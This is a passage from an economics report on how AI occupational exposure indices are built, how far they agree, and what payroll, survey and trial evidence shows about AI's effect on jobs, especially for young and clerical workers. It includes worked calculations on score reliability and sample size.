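A clerk with savings can turn down a similar job at lower pay, so the people who take such jobs may be those who couldn't afford to wait. But extra time to search, whether funded by severance pay or longer unemployment benefits, seems to do little for later pay. In Austria, nine more weeks of benefits raised pay in the next job by 0.5%, and a German study found that longer benefits lowered it.

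### Trials of advice and retraining

Random assignment removes most of these problems, because the workers who get advice are no different on average from those who don't. In the best-known trial, published in 2019, Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller invited about 300 job seekers in Edinburgh to search for real vacancies in a computer room once a week for 12 weeks. After the first few weeks, half saw vacancies from other occupations alongside the ones they had asked for. The software suggested occupations that people in a job seeker's preferred occupation had often moved to, and others that O\*NET listed as needing similar skills.

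The advice led people to consider a wider range of jobs, and they got 44% more interviews. Most of the gain went to people who had been searching narrowly. The trial was too small to show whether more people found work or whether the jobs were good. The advice also combined past moves with skill links, so the trial can't show which of the two was useful.

A later trial by the same researchers tested automated suggestions on an online job search platform for long-term unemployed people in Britain. The main outcomes were whether people found a stable job and whether they earned more than a set amount. The effects were positive, but statistically clear only among people who used the platform at least once. That comparison is fair if the suggestions didn't influence who used the platform. Treated people also found more jobs in the occupations the software suggested, which is good evidence that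 suggestions can change which occupations people end up in.

The trial most relevant to AI took place in Denmark, where Steffen Altmann, Anita Glenny, Robert Mahlstedt and Alexander Sebald gave unemployed people vacancy information and occupational recommendations through an online dashboard. They varied the share of job seekers who received this advice by region. In regions where fewer than half received it, recipients' earnings and working hours rose by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. Where more received it, they competed with each other and the gains shrank. This is experimental evidence of the crowding that labour-market simulations predict. Because of crowding, a small successful trial can overstate how much the same advice would help a whole occupation of displaced clerks.

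Retraining has been harder to test. Hyman and colleagues studied more than 1.6 million spells of training in US programmes, but without random assignment, caseworkers may have sent the most promising clerks to the best courses. They also estimated that in 25–40% of occupations, workers can raise their pay by moving into work that uses AI more. If that is right, a map that only allows moves to less exposed work would leave out some good options.

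None of these studies tested whether the closest suggestions worked best. They show that advice can help, but not how much of the help came from measuring skills, hearing about more vacancies, or being encouraged to look further.

### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would recruit people displaced from exposed occupations such as clerical work, and randomly give each person one of three equally long lists of suggested jobs. The first list would rank jobs by skill distance, the second by how often people had made the move before, and the third by skill distance with more exposed jobs removed. The office clerk would find claims work at the top of the first list and community health work at the top of the third. A second random draw would select some people in each group to receive money for the fees and living costs of any course or licence their chosen job required.

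If the skill list led to higher earnings than the list of past moves, skill measures would add information that past moves don't contain. If the offer to pay for a licence made a large difference and the choice of list made little, credentials would be the main obstacle. The experiment should also vary the share of people treated from town to town, as in Denmark, to measure competition.

The main practical difficulty is size. To detect a difference δ in average earnings between two groups, with the usual statistical standards, each group needs about this many people:

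$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose σ, the standard deviation of earnings, is $25,000 a year, and a good list raises the earnings of people who follow it by $1,500. If everyone follows the list, each group needs about 4,400 people. If one in five people follows it, the average gain for the group falls to $300, and each group needs about 109,000. Paying for courses would make people more likely to follow the advice, which would help them and reduce the number needed.

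The researchers would also have to include people who never found work, and follow everyone for long enough. After two years, a clerk who took a familiar job at once will probably be ahead of one who spent 18 months training. In the German data, workers who moved to more demanding jobs took up to seven years to recover their earnings. AI will have changed by then, so a trial that started now would need to record each destination job's exposure to AI every year to distinguish whether a move failed because the worker lacked the skills or because the job changed.

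## Where exposure indices agree and where they conflict

A trial that tracked each destination's exposure every year would have to choose an index, and the choice could change its results. Two indices can rank occupations in nearly the same order and still differ widely on how many workers are highly exposed, which a government needs to know to plan a retraining budget. They can also agree on most occupations but disagree on the one a clerk wants to enter, and she needs only that occupation's score and her current one's.

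### The ranking of occupations

Indices of what language models could do mostly rank occupations similarly. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared three indices across 773 US occupations and found a correlation of 0.86 between Eloundou's GPT-4 ratings and the Felten index, although the first is built from tasks and the second from abilities. Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, score every O\*NET task from 0 to 100 for how much AI could help with it. The resulting index ranks occupations much as the Eloundou and Felten indices do.

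| Indices compared | Correlation | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou (GPT-4 ratings) and Felten | 0.86 | Rai |
| Claude's ratings and Eloundou's γ | 0.85 | Espinal Maya |
| Claude's ratings and Felten | 0.79 | Espinal Maya |
| Claude's ratings and Eloundou's α | 0.21 | Espinal Maya |
| Seven-model index fitted to Claude use, and Eloundou's β | 0.85 | Mouchel and colleagues |
| Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure and Eloundou's β | 0.64 | Mouchel and colleagues |
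| Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure and Steele and Cruz's index | 0.89 | Steele and Cruz |
| Webb and Felten | 0.03 | Rai |
| Webb and Eloundou (GPT-4 ratings) | −0.03 | Rai |

Rai compared three indices and found that Webb's patent index was almost unrelated to the other two. Steele and Cruz plotted several indices against one another and found that Frey and Osborne's probabilities had no correlation with Eloundou's scores and very little with those of Webb or of Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Frank and others that compared a decade of exposure measures and found that some pairs were negatively correlated.

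The strong correlations between the indices are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because the indices share source data. Yu (2026) points out in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* that the Eloundou and Felten scores aren't independent, since both use O\*NET. If O\*NET describes an occupation badly, both scores are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

Even closely correlated indices can lead to different conclusions. Yu compared Eloundou's and Felten's exposure scores with 21 O\*NET ratings of hazards, dirt, repetition and lack of discretion at work. On both indices, less exposed occupations had worse conditions, which matters to a clerk thinking of leaving office work. After adjusting for physical demands, education and training, and pay, Yu still found this link with Felten's scores but could no longer detect it with Eloundou's.

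The indices agree fairly well on which occupations AI could eventually help with, but much less on where an ordinary chatbot alone is enough today, which is what Eloundou's α measures. Espinal Maya's index has a correlation of 0.85 with γ, which also counts software that companies could build, but only 0.21 with α. In the original study, the human raters and GPT-4 also agreed much less on α than on γ. Mouchel and colleagues' ranking of occupations had a correlation of 0.92 with the 2023 ranking when software-dependent tasks got half credit, and 0.54 when those tasks got none.

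Espinal Maya also used principal component analysis to find out how many separate things the indices measure. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between occupations, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains. Across 11 indices, the first component explained 62% of the variation and the second 15%. Espinal Maya interprets the first as AI's general relevance to cognitive work and the second as the difference between helping workers and replacing them.

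The 77% probably overstates how much independent researchers agree, because the 11 indices include several versions of Eloundou's scores, and near-copies inflate the first component. The analysis also covers only 207 occupations. The interpretation of the second component is doubtful because Eloundou's α falls on the "replacing" side. A task counts towards α if a chatbot alone can halve the time it takes, which is not evidence that the worker becomes unnecessary.

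### How many jobs count as highly exposed

Exposure indices agree far more on how jobs rank than on how many jobs are highly exposed. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) gave the same rubric to nine models from three developers. Each model rated 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups, and the researchers weighted the ratings by how important surveyed workers said each activity was in their own job. The correlation between any two models' rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 varied from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on which model did the rating.

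A fixed cutoff can turn a moderate difference in scores into a large difference in the share of jobs counted as exposed. Average exposure in the British study ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 across the nine models. If, as a simplification, each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest-scoring model would put 2% of jobs above a cutoff of 0.5 and the highest-scoring 34%, even if both ranked every job in the same order.

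The definition of exposure has a similar effect. Henseke and colleagues count a task as exposed if AI could save a quarter of the time it takes, because they consider even modest savings important. When they raised the threshold to half the time, as in Eloundou's rubric, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%. The rankings under the two thresholds correlated at about 0.9.

Giving the raters more information can also change the count. Mouchel and colleagues compared their models' ratings with and without background material and step-by-step instructions. With the models weighted equally, the additions reduced the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 69 million to 39 million. They hardly affected how well the ranking matched recorded use of Claude.

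A claim that some percentage of workers is highly exposed means little without the model, rubric and cutoff used to produce it. Percentile ranks avoid this problem, and Henseke and colleagues use them in all their later analysis. But ranks don't show the overall level of exposure, which a worker needs to know when deciding how urgently to retrain.

### Which occupations the indices disagree about

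Steele and Cruz list the two most exposed occupations in each index. Only one occupation appears twice:

| Index | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Mechanical drafters, morticians |
| Webb | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians |
| Felten | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners |
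| Eloundou | Telephone operators, telemarketers |
| Steele and Cruz | Database warehouse specialists, business intelligence analysts |

Telemarketers score high in two very different indices because their work is mostly talking from a script. It needs little of the creativity, dexterity or social skill that Frey and Osborne expected machines to lack, and a language model can produce the words. Morticians probably rank so high because the scores by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock are close enough that small differences in ratings can move an occupation far up the list.

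Clerks score high on most indices of what AI could do, including Frey and Osborne's. Steele and Cruz compared six job types and found that routine office jobs had the highest average exposure across six indices. But several clerical occupations rank low in actual AI use, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. One likely reason is that much clerical work takes place in company systems that a chatbot can't reach. The way conversations are matched to jobs may also contribute. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers and found that measures based on chat records put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share.

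Manual workers score low on indices of exposure to language models. All nine of Henseke and colleagues' models ranked physical strength and stamina as the two least exposed of the 44 activities, and placed basic construction, storage and factory work among the eight least exposed of 78 occupations. However, Frey and Osborne, and also Webb, rate hands-on jobs as highly exposed. Their measures include robots and other hardware, which Eloundou's rubric leaves out. The indices disagree because they measure different technologies, so better ratings of language models can't resolve the conflict.

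Engineers and technicians also rank near the top of Webb's index because inventors patent a lot of equipment for their fields. Eloundou's scores are highest for office, business and artistic jobs, where language models can help with more of the work than in jobs that combine writing reports with physical tasks such as inspecting a bridge.

Teachers are among the most exposed workers in the Felten index, because it counts speaking, understanding and explaining as abilities that AI is acquiring. Steele and Cruz's index, built from usage records, also ranks jobs that involve helping and teaching people as the most exposed, partly because people often ask Claude for lesson plans. Frey and Osborne, however, assumed that people have an advantage in dealing with other people, as did Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock. Both views could be right about different parts of the job, since a teacher who uses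 Claude to plan a lesson still has to teach it.

Exposure ratings for health workers depend heavily on whether raters look at paperwork or patient care. Genetic counsellors rank first on the Felten list because their work is mostly explanation. In Mouchel and colleagues' index, which judges a task by its most time-consuming step, healthcare practitioners had one of the largest falls in exposure of any occupational group compared with the 2023 ratings.

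Managers score high on the Felten index, which rates business and leadership jobs among the most exposed. Frey and Osborne count negotiation and persuasion among the obstacles to automation, which lowers the scores of jobs that rely on them. Even models using the same rubric rate managers differently. Lund and colleagues report that, in research by Yin and others, the largest disagreements were over supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical tasks. "Supervise staff" could mean drafting rotas, which a chatbot can do, or settling an argument between two employees, which it probably can't.

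These choices also determine whether exposure rises or falls with pay. Steele and Cruz found that exposure falls steeply as pay rises in the Frey and Osborne index, has no relation to pay in the index by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, and rises with pay in the four newer ones. A clerk who moves into a better-paid job to avoid automation would therefore tend to become less exposed as measured by a 2013 index, but more exposed as measured by a 2023 one.

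An occupation's score can change a lot even when the overall ranking changes little. Mouchel and colleagues' calibrated index, the version fitted to Claude use, has a rank correlation of 0.91 with the 2023 scores. Yet the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. The new score for court reporters may well be too low, because records of Claude use wouldn't show transcription done by other AI software.

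### When a different AI does the rating

Eloundou's rubric is now the standard one, and many researchers use an AI model to apply it. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested whether the choice of model matters by rerunning the rubric with three newer models. Mean exposure varied 3.6-fold, and agreement between raters was as low as 57%.

The researchers then used each set of scores to estimate how AI had affected employment, by comparing changes over time in more and less exposed groups. In data on individuals, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. In data on counties, one set of scores gave a statistically significant negative effect and another gave a positive effect that could have been chance. A constant difference between two models' scores could not have changed the sign, so the models must also have disagreed about which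 occupations are more exposed than others.

In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin explains the consequences for workers and reports that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51% across four models, including GPT-4. Yin probably means the average share of tasks, because GPT-4 labelled 13.5% of tasks as directly exposed in 2023, and 51 divided by 14 is the same 3.6. Yin also reports that employment effects ranged from losses to gains, but doesn't mention that the gains were not statistically significant.

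Part of the spread may reflect progress in AI, but Yin and her co-authors argue that researchers can't update old scores simply by giving the old rubric to a new model. In a passage quoted in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, they call this "circular" because the technology being studied is also the measuring instrument.

Henseke and colleagues' results are more reassuring, and more informative about the source of the trouble. They treat the score that rater *r* gives to an activity in an occupational group as the sum of four parts:

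$$G(r)=G^{*}+b+\delta(r)+u(r)$$

Here *G*\* is the true exposure and *b* is a mistake that all the raters share. δ(*r*) is a tendency of one model or developer, and *u*(*r*) is a one-off error by that rater on that activity. The researchers changed one feature of the rating process at a time and measured reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects stable differences between the activities:

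| What changes between ratings | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed (two models tested) | 0.96 and 0.89 |
| The wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| The model version, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
| The developer | 0.76 |
| The model version, within Google | 0.75 |

Reliability across all nine raters was 0.75. Most of the disagreement was one-off error, which averages out. Moving to a new version from the same developer could change the ratings as much as switching to another developer's model, so a researcher who reruns an index with the latest model may mistake the effect of changing raters for a change in AI.

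Exposure ratings depend more on the question asked than on which model answers it. When Henseke and colleagues had a model use Eloundou's original rubric, which asks for a single label, agreement with that model's usual ratings was only 0.57, lower than between any two of the nine models answering the same question. The original rubric was also somewhat worse at predicting which British workers report using AI. The difference in questions may partly explain why Yin and colleagues found large disagreements with the 2023 rubric, while Henseke and colleagues, who ask for probabilities, found fairly steady rankings.

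Espinal Maya's results support both sides. Two Claude models had a correlation of 0.76 over 3,666 tasks, but their correlations with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini were only 0.41 and 0.31, though these are weak evidence because they cover just 114 tasks. Even the two Claude models' scores differed by almost 16 points out of 100 on average, which is a lot for anyone interested in a particular task. Espinal Maya also tried four wordings of the question and describes the resulting rankings as robust, but some pairs of wordings had correlations of only 0.33 and 0.45, ignoring the sign where one wording asked the reverse.

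Disagreement between raters changes some findings but not others. Henseke and colleagues estimated how pay changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones. The estimate was negative with all nine sets of scores, although the decline had begun before ChatGPT. They did the same for job adverts, allowing for how easily people can do each job from home. Seven sets of scores gave a significant positive estimate and two gave a small negative one.

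Exposure measures based on usage don't rely on AI to assess AI, but their results depend on the choice of data. Yin and Ogut built ten versions of an exposure score that differed only in which conversation records they used. Switching from the consumer version of Claude to companies' API requests reversed the sign of the estimated effect on employment in every release that had both. In their hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund, ranking occupations by raw platform data would send 39% of the money to occupations that don't count as exposed once the ranking accounts for how many people work in each.

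### Do the indices mostly measure desk work?

Rai objects that two of the most cited indices mainly measure how much an occupation relies on cognitive work. The Felten index correlates at 0.85 with a measure of how much cognitive ability an occupation needs and at −0.91 with a measure of manual ability. For Eloundou's scores, the correlations are 0.70 and −0.83. A single factor also accounts for about 88% of the variation among the AI applications behind the Felten index, so each application adds little to the others. A study could therefore find that "exposed" occupations did badly when the cause was something else that affected office work, such as the shift to remote work.

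An accurate index of language models should correlate with cognitive work, because that is the work language models do. The correlations would be a problem only if the indices contained nothing else. A rough check is to take Rai's correlations and work out how closely the Eloundou and Felten scores agree among occupations that need the same amount of manual ability:

$$\frac{0.86-(-0.91)(-0.83)}{\sqrt{(1-0.91^2)(1-0.83^2)}}\approx 0.45$$

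The same calculation with cognitive ability gives 0.70. Both figures assume straight-line relationships. So the indices share information beyond the division between office and manual work, but their 0.86 agreement is a poor guide to how well they would rank two desk jobs.

Other evidence also suggests that the indices separate office work from manual work better than they separate one office job from another. In the British study, managers, professionals and technicians were on average at the 69th percentile for exposure. The next group, including clerks, was at the 65th, while skilled trades, personal services and sales were at the 29th. All nine models ranked both office groups above the manual and service jobs, but two ranked the clerks' group above the managers' group.

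Mouchel and colleagues found a similar weakness in the 2023 ratings. They measured how often a task people use Claude for has a higher score than a task they don't, where 0.5 is chance. The 2023 ratings reached 0.77 across all tasks, but only 0.54 among the tasks they rated as exposed. The newer seven-model ratings reached between 0.64 and 0.67 on those tasks. Recorded use is an imperfect measure of exposure, but a score that barely predicts use among office tasks is little help in choosing between office jobs.

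Bick and colleagues' survey gives another reason not to rely on fine distinctions between exposure scores. The scores explained some, but far from all, of the variation in AI use between occupations and tasks. In most occupations and tasks with any AI use, fewer than half of workers use it. Two clerks in the same occupation may therefore differ greatly in their experience of AI, and an occupation-level index cannot show this.

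### Why the difference between two scores is less reliable

A map of safer moves uses the difference between two occupations' exposure scores, which is usually less reliable than either score. The map pairs occupations that need similar skills, so their exposure tends to be similar too. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of what the scores have in common but keeps the errors in both.

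Suppose each score has a reliability of 0.8, so that 20% of the variation is error, and that origins and destinations have a correlation of 0.6. If each score has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.8. The errors contribute 0.2 each, or 0.4 in total. Only half of the variation in the difference is therefore real. In general, if both scores have the same variance and reliability and their errors are independent:

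$$R_{\text{difference}}=\frac{R-r}{1-r}=\frac{0.8-0.6}{1-0.6}=0.5$$

*R* is the reliability of each score and *r* is the correlation between origin and destination scores. The table shows the result for other values. The columns for 0.75 and 0.96 use the British reliabilities for one rater and for the average of nine. Those reliabilities are for ratings of activities, so they are only a guide to the reliability of scores for whole occupations.

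| Correlation between origin and destination | Each score 0.75 | Each score 0.80 | Each score 0.90 | Each score 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The difference between two occupations' exposure scores is less reliable when the scores tend to be similar. Careers advisers therefore face a trade-off, because a move to a similar occupation is easier for the worker, but the measured fall in exposure is more likely to be wrong.

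In the invented map of safer moves, moving from clerical work to community health work lowered exposure from 0.55 to 0.35, which met the required fall of at least 0.15. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.19, as Eloundou's automation scores do in Steele and Cruz's data, and that destinations are on average as exposed as origins. If the measured difference has a reliability of 0.5, the best estimate of the true fall is half the measured one, or 0.10. Community health work then has an 88% chance of being less exposed than clerical work, but only a 28% chance of being less exposed by at least 0.15. For dental assisting, with a measured fall of 0.40, the best estimate is 0.20, and the chance of meeting the requirement is 72%.

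A list of transitions sorted by measured fall in exposure will therefore overstate the falls at the top, because occupations with mistakenly low scores collect there. An adviser could correct for this by shrinking every measured fall before applying the cutoff, or by requiring a larger fall when the two occupations are similar.

The calculation may understate reliability for some moves, because errors are not always independent. A model that overrates the exposure of typing and filing will overrate both an office clerk and a claims clerk, and subtracting one score from the other will cancel part of the error. If the errors in the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the reliability in the example would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Shared errors cancel much less in a move from office work to dental assisting, which is the kind of move the maps recommend to clerks. If every rater overrates the exposure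 of office work by 0.1 and is right about dental assisting, the measured fall in exposure will be 0.1 too large.

### When averaging helps

Averaging ratings from several models that answer the same question clearly helps. If each of *k* raters has reliability *R* and their errors are independent, the average has the reliability:

$$R_k=\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

If each rater has a reliability of 0.75, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.90 and the average of nine has 0.96, which matches what Henseke and colleagues found. If origin and destination scores correlate at 0.6, the reliability of their difference rises from 0.38 with one rater to 0.75 with three and 0.90 with nine. In the clerk's example, if nine raters still measured a fall of 0.20, the chance that the true fall is at least 0.15 would rise from 28% to 72%. Most of the improvement comes from the first few raters, so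 running a rubric through three models from different developers and generations is an inexpensive precaution.

Adding raters does not remove the shared mistake *b*. Language models learn from much of the same text, including articles about which jobs AI will affect, so they may all repeat the same conventional opinion. A ranking with a reliability of 0.96 can therefore still be wrong in ways that every model shares. Fitting the average to real use might correct this, but the result depends on whose use the researchers have data on. When Mouchel and colleagues weighted their seven models to fit Claude records, one model received 51% of the weight, two received none, and the rank correlation with occupations' observed exposure hardly changed.

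The case for averaging different indices is weaker, because they measure different things. Frank and others combined five established exposure frameworks, giving more weight to the most informative scores, and Lund and colleagues report that this combination predicted unemployment risk much better than any single score. That is a good reason to combine indices for predicting a known outcome. But a worker choosing an occupation to move into cares about what AI will do over the next decade, and weights can't be fitted to outcomes that haven't happened yet.

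Averaging indices with equal weights also favours the view that more of them share. If a researcher standardised the Felten, Eloundou and Webb scores and averaged them, the correlations that Rai found imply that the average would correlate at 0.87 with Felten, 0.84 with Eloundou and only 0.46 with Webb, because Felten and Eloundou are similar and Webb is different. The BLS categories have less of this problem, because the indices of potential that BLS combines all describe similar kinds of AI. Their median is a steadier measure of exposure to language models, but for the same reason it is of little use for measuring exposure to robots.

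Averaging indices can also hide the risk a worker most needs to know about. Suppose a manual trade is 1.5 standard deviations below average on a language-model index and 1.5 above on a patent index that covers hardware. Its average is zero, the same as an office job that is average on both. But the trade is either very safe or very exposed depending on whether robots stay clumsy or improve, while the office job is moderately exposed either way.

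A better approach for career advice is to average the raters' scores within each index but treat indices that describe different technologies as separate scenarios. A move would then count as robust only if the destination's exposure is acceptable in every scenario the worker considers plausible. This would shorten the list of robust moves and leave some clerks with none.

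## Does a high exposure score predict fewer jobs?

An exposure index that ranks occupations consistently is still no use to a career changer if the occupations it ranks highest don't lose jobs. Researchers now have more than three years of employment data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is enough for a first check of whether those occupations do lose jobs.

### The case for trusting outcomes over scores

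Exposure scores leave out prices, customers, laws and how firms reorganise, but payroll records reflect all of these, even if researchers didn't consider them. Chanoi (2026) writes in *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work* that task-based estimates "cannot replace analyses of what is actually happening".

Similar scores have misled people before. According to Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory, a prominent attempt to measure which jobs firms could move abroad classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later.

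One reason a score can mislead is that customers may buy more when work gets cheaper, which Steele and Cruz give as a reason why employment in exposed fields could rise. Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of the hours in an occupation at almost no cost, and firms pass all the savings on to customers. Employment then changes by:

$$\frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}=(1-a)^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

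Here ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If AI automates 30% of bookkeepers' hours, their exposure score is the same whatever ε is, but employment falls by 16% if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and rises by 43% if ε is 2.

Job figures for mid-2026 reflect hiring decisions firms made based on the AI of 2025 or early 2026, but a clerk choosing a two-year course needs to know about jobs in 2030. An exposure score that reliably predicted employment would be more useful to her than these figures. So far, though, studies using the scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*.

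### What payroll records show

The most detailed evidence of a negative effect comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026, which have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' β score and compared employment in November 2022 with June 2026:

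| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

Young workers' jobs in exposed occupations fell to 0.89 times their 2022 level. If they had kept pace with those in other occupations, they would have reached 1.10 times that level, so the shortfall is 19% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation a year earlier gave 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

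The 19% gap counts some moves between occupations twice, so it doesn't measure how many jobs AI destroyed. If a young person who would have become an office clerk becomes a care assistant instead, exposed employment falls and other employment rises, and both changes widen the gap. For every 100 jobs this age group held in 2022, about 57 were in exposed occupations and 43 in others. By 2026, those numbers were about 51 and 47. If the exposed occupations had kept their share of the remaining 98 jobs, they would have had 56, so the shortfall is 9%. The true loss is probably between 9% and 19%, depending on how many young people switched.

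Employers mostly made this adjustment by hiring fewer young people. Young workers' likelihood of leaving their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it.

The fall is also concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. Using Anthropic's records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that employment growth among 22–25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automated use. The difference was under 4 points for ages 26–30 and close to zero for older groups. Complementary use was not linked to falling employment among the young, and was associated with about 2 points more growth among workers aged 41–49. This age pattern is the strongest reason to suspect that AI contributed to the fall, although tasks that people can hand to a chatbot may also be easy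 to give to contractors or older software.

Even in these data, exposure scores only weakly predict whether employment in a particular occupation rose or fell. Early-career employment rose in about 60% of occupations in the least exposed fifth and about 30% of those in the most exposed fifth. Predicting growth for every occupation in the first group and decline for every one in the second would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

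The size of the effect may not hold for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 13 points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth in ADP's data. The gap was only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They conflict in education, health and public administration, where employment in the most exposed jobs grew 7 points less in ADP's data but 25 points more in the survey. Young people may have moved to employers outside ADP's sample, which includes few very small firms. Changes to the survey's population weights may also explain some of the difference.

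### Studies that find little effect

Comparing occupations can't show whether the employers that hired fewer young people were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could test this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations including office clerks, accountants and software developers. They linked the answers to official records and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%.

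Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, even where the employer also provided its own chatbot and training. The pattern is similar in France, where Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, while total employment didn't differ between firms using AI intensively and other firms.

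These findings are evidence against the simplest account, in which a firm buys a chatbot and stops hiring juniors. They don't rule out an effect on jobs at both adopters and non-adopters. A firm that expects AI to improve may leave a junior post empty before it buys any AI tools, and a firm that uses AI well may take customers from one that doesn't. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long office tasks.

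Survey data on unemployment also show little link to exposure. *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, used five measures of exposure. On its main measure, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to move to less exposed occupations. However, on two measures that used language models to rate exposure, unemployment rose 0.2 and 0.3 points more among exposed workers.

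Yale's Budget Lab looked for AI's effects in the mix of occupations, reasoning that any large restructuring would change how many people do each kind of work. Brookings reports that over three years the mix changed about as fast as it did after computers and the internet became commercial products, and that the change hasn't accelerated since ChatGPT's release.

Much of this is compatible with the ADP results. People aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, so even a 19% shortfall among them would amount to roughly 2% of exposed jobs. Anthropic's study of unemployment could only have detected a difference of at least about one percentage point between exposed and unexposed workers. Surveys also record an unemployed person's last occupation, so a graduate who never got a first job as an analyst doesn't count as an unemployed analyst. When Massenkoff and McCrory looked at job starts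 instead, they found that 22–25-year-olds entered highly exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate after ChatGPT than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. They found no such fall for older workers.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided the problem of missing occupations by studying recent graduates as a group. They found no spike in unemployment in June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The results held when they included people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job. This makes a large rise in joblessness among recent graduates unlikely, but it does not show whether they are settling for jobs they would once have turned down.

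*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), which covers nine broad occupational groups in a panel of countries, also gives mixed results. Employment grew faster in the more exposed groups, but those groups did relatively worse when a country's index of AI hiring was higher. According to the paper, the second result may reflect the business cycle, because office work responds to booms and slumps differently from other work.

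### Remote work, interest rates and education

Remote work may also have affected exposed occupations at about the same time, as Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder*. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job.

Lambert and Schindler measured an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its job adverts in 2021–22 that offered it. Across 683 occupations, this measure and Eloundou's AI score had a rank correlation of 0.77. The researchers then used 407 million job adverts and records of 243 million hires, mostly from online résumés, in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They mainly examined how the junior share of new hires changed after 2022.

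A study that includes only AI exposure will credit AI with part of the effect of remote work. If both measures have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is roughly:

$$b_{\text{AI alone}} = b_{\text{AI}} + \rho\, b_{\text{remote}}$$

On its own, one standard deviation more AI exposure went with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the junior share. With remote work also included, the fall for each standard deviation was 0.41 points for AI exposure and 1.42 for remote work. A correlation of about 0.65 between the two measures would explain the difference, since 0.41 + 0.65 × 1.42 is 1.33. On these estimates, about 70% of the apparent effect of AI came from remote work.

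Lambert and Schindler also matched firms with similar occupations and found that those whose adverts had offered remote work in 2021–22 later hired a smaller share of juniors, by about 1 percentage point. They had no equivalent record of which firms adopted AI, so the comparison between remote work and AI is somewhat uneven. It uses what employers offered for remote work, but a language model's estimate of what AI could do. In simulations, random errors in the AI scores couldn't explain the result, but the simulations don't cover systematic errors, such as any that arise because the ratings date from 2023.

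Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same remote-work measure on ADP's data, along with other rival explanations. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22–25, in the firms ADP has followed since 2018:

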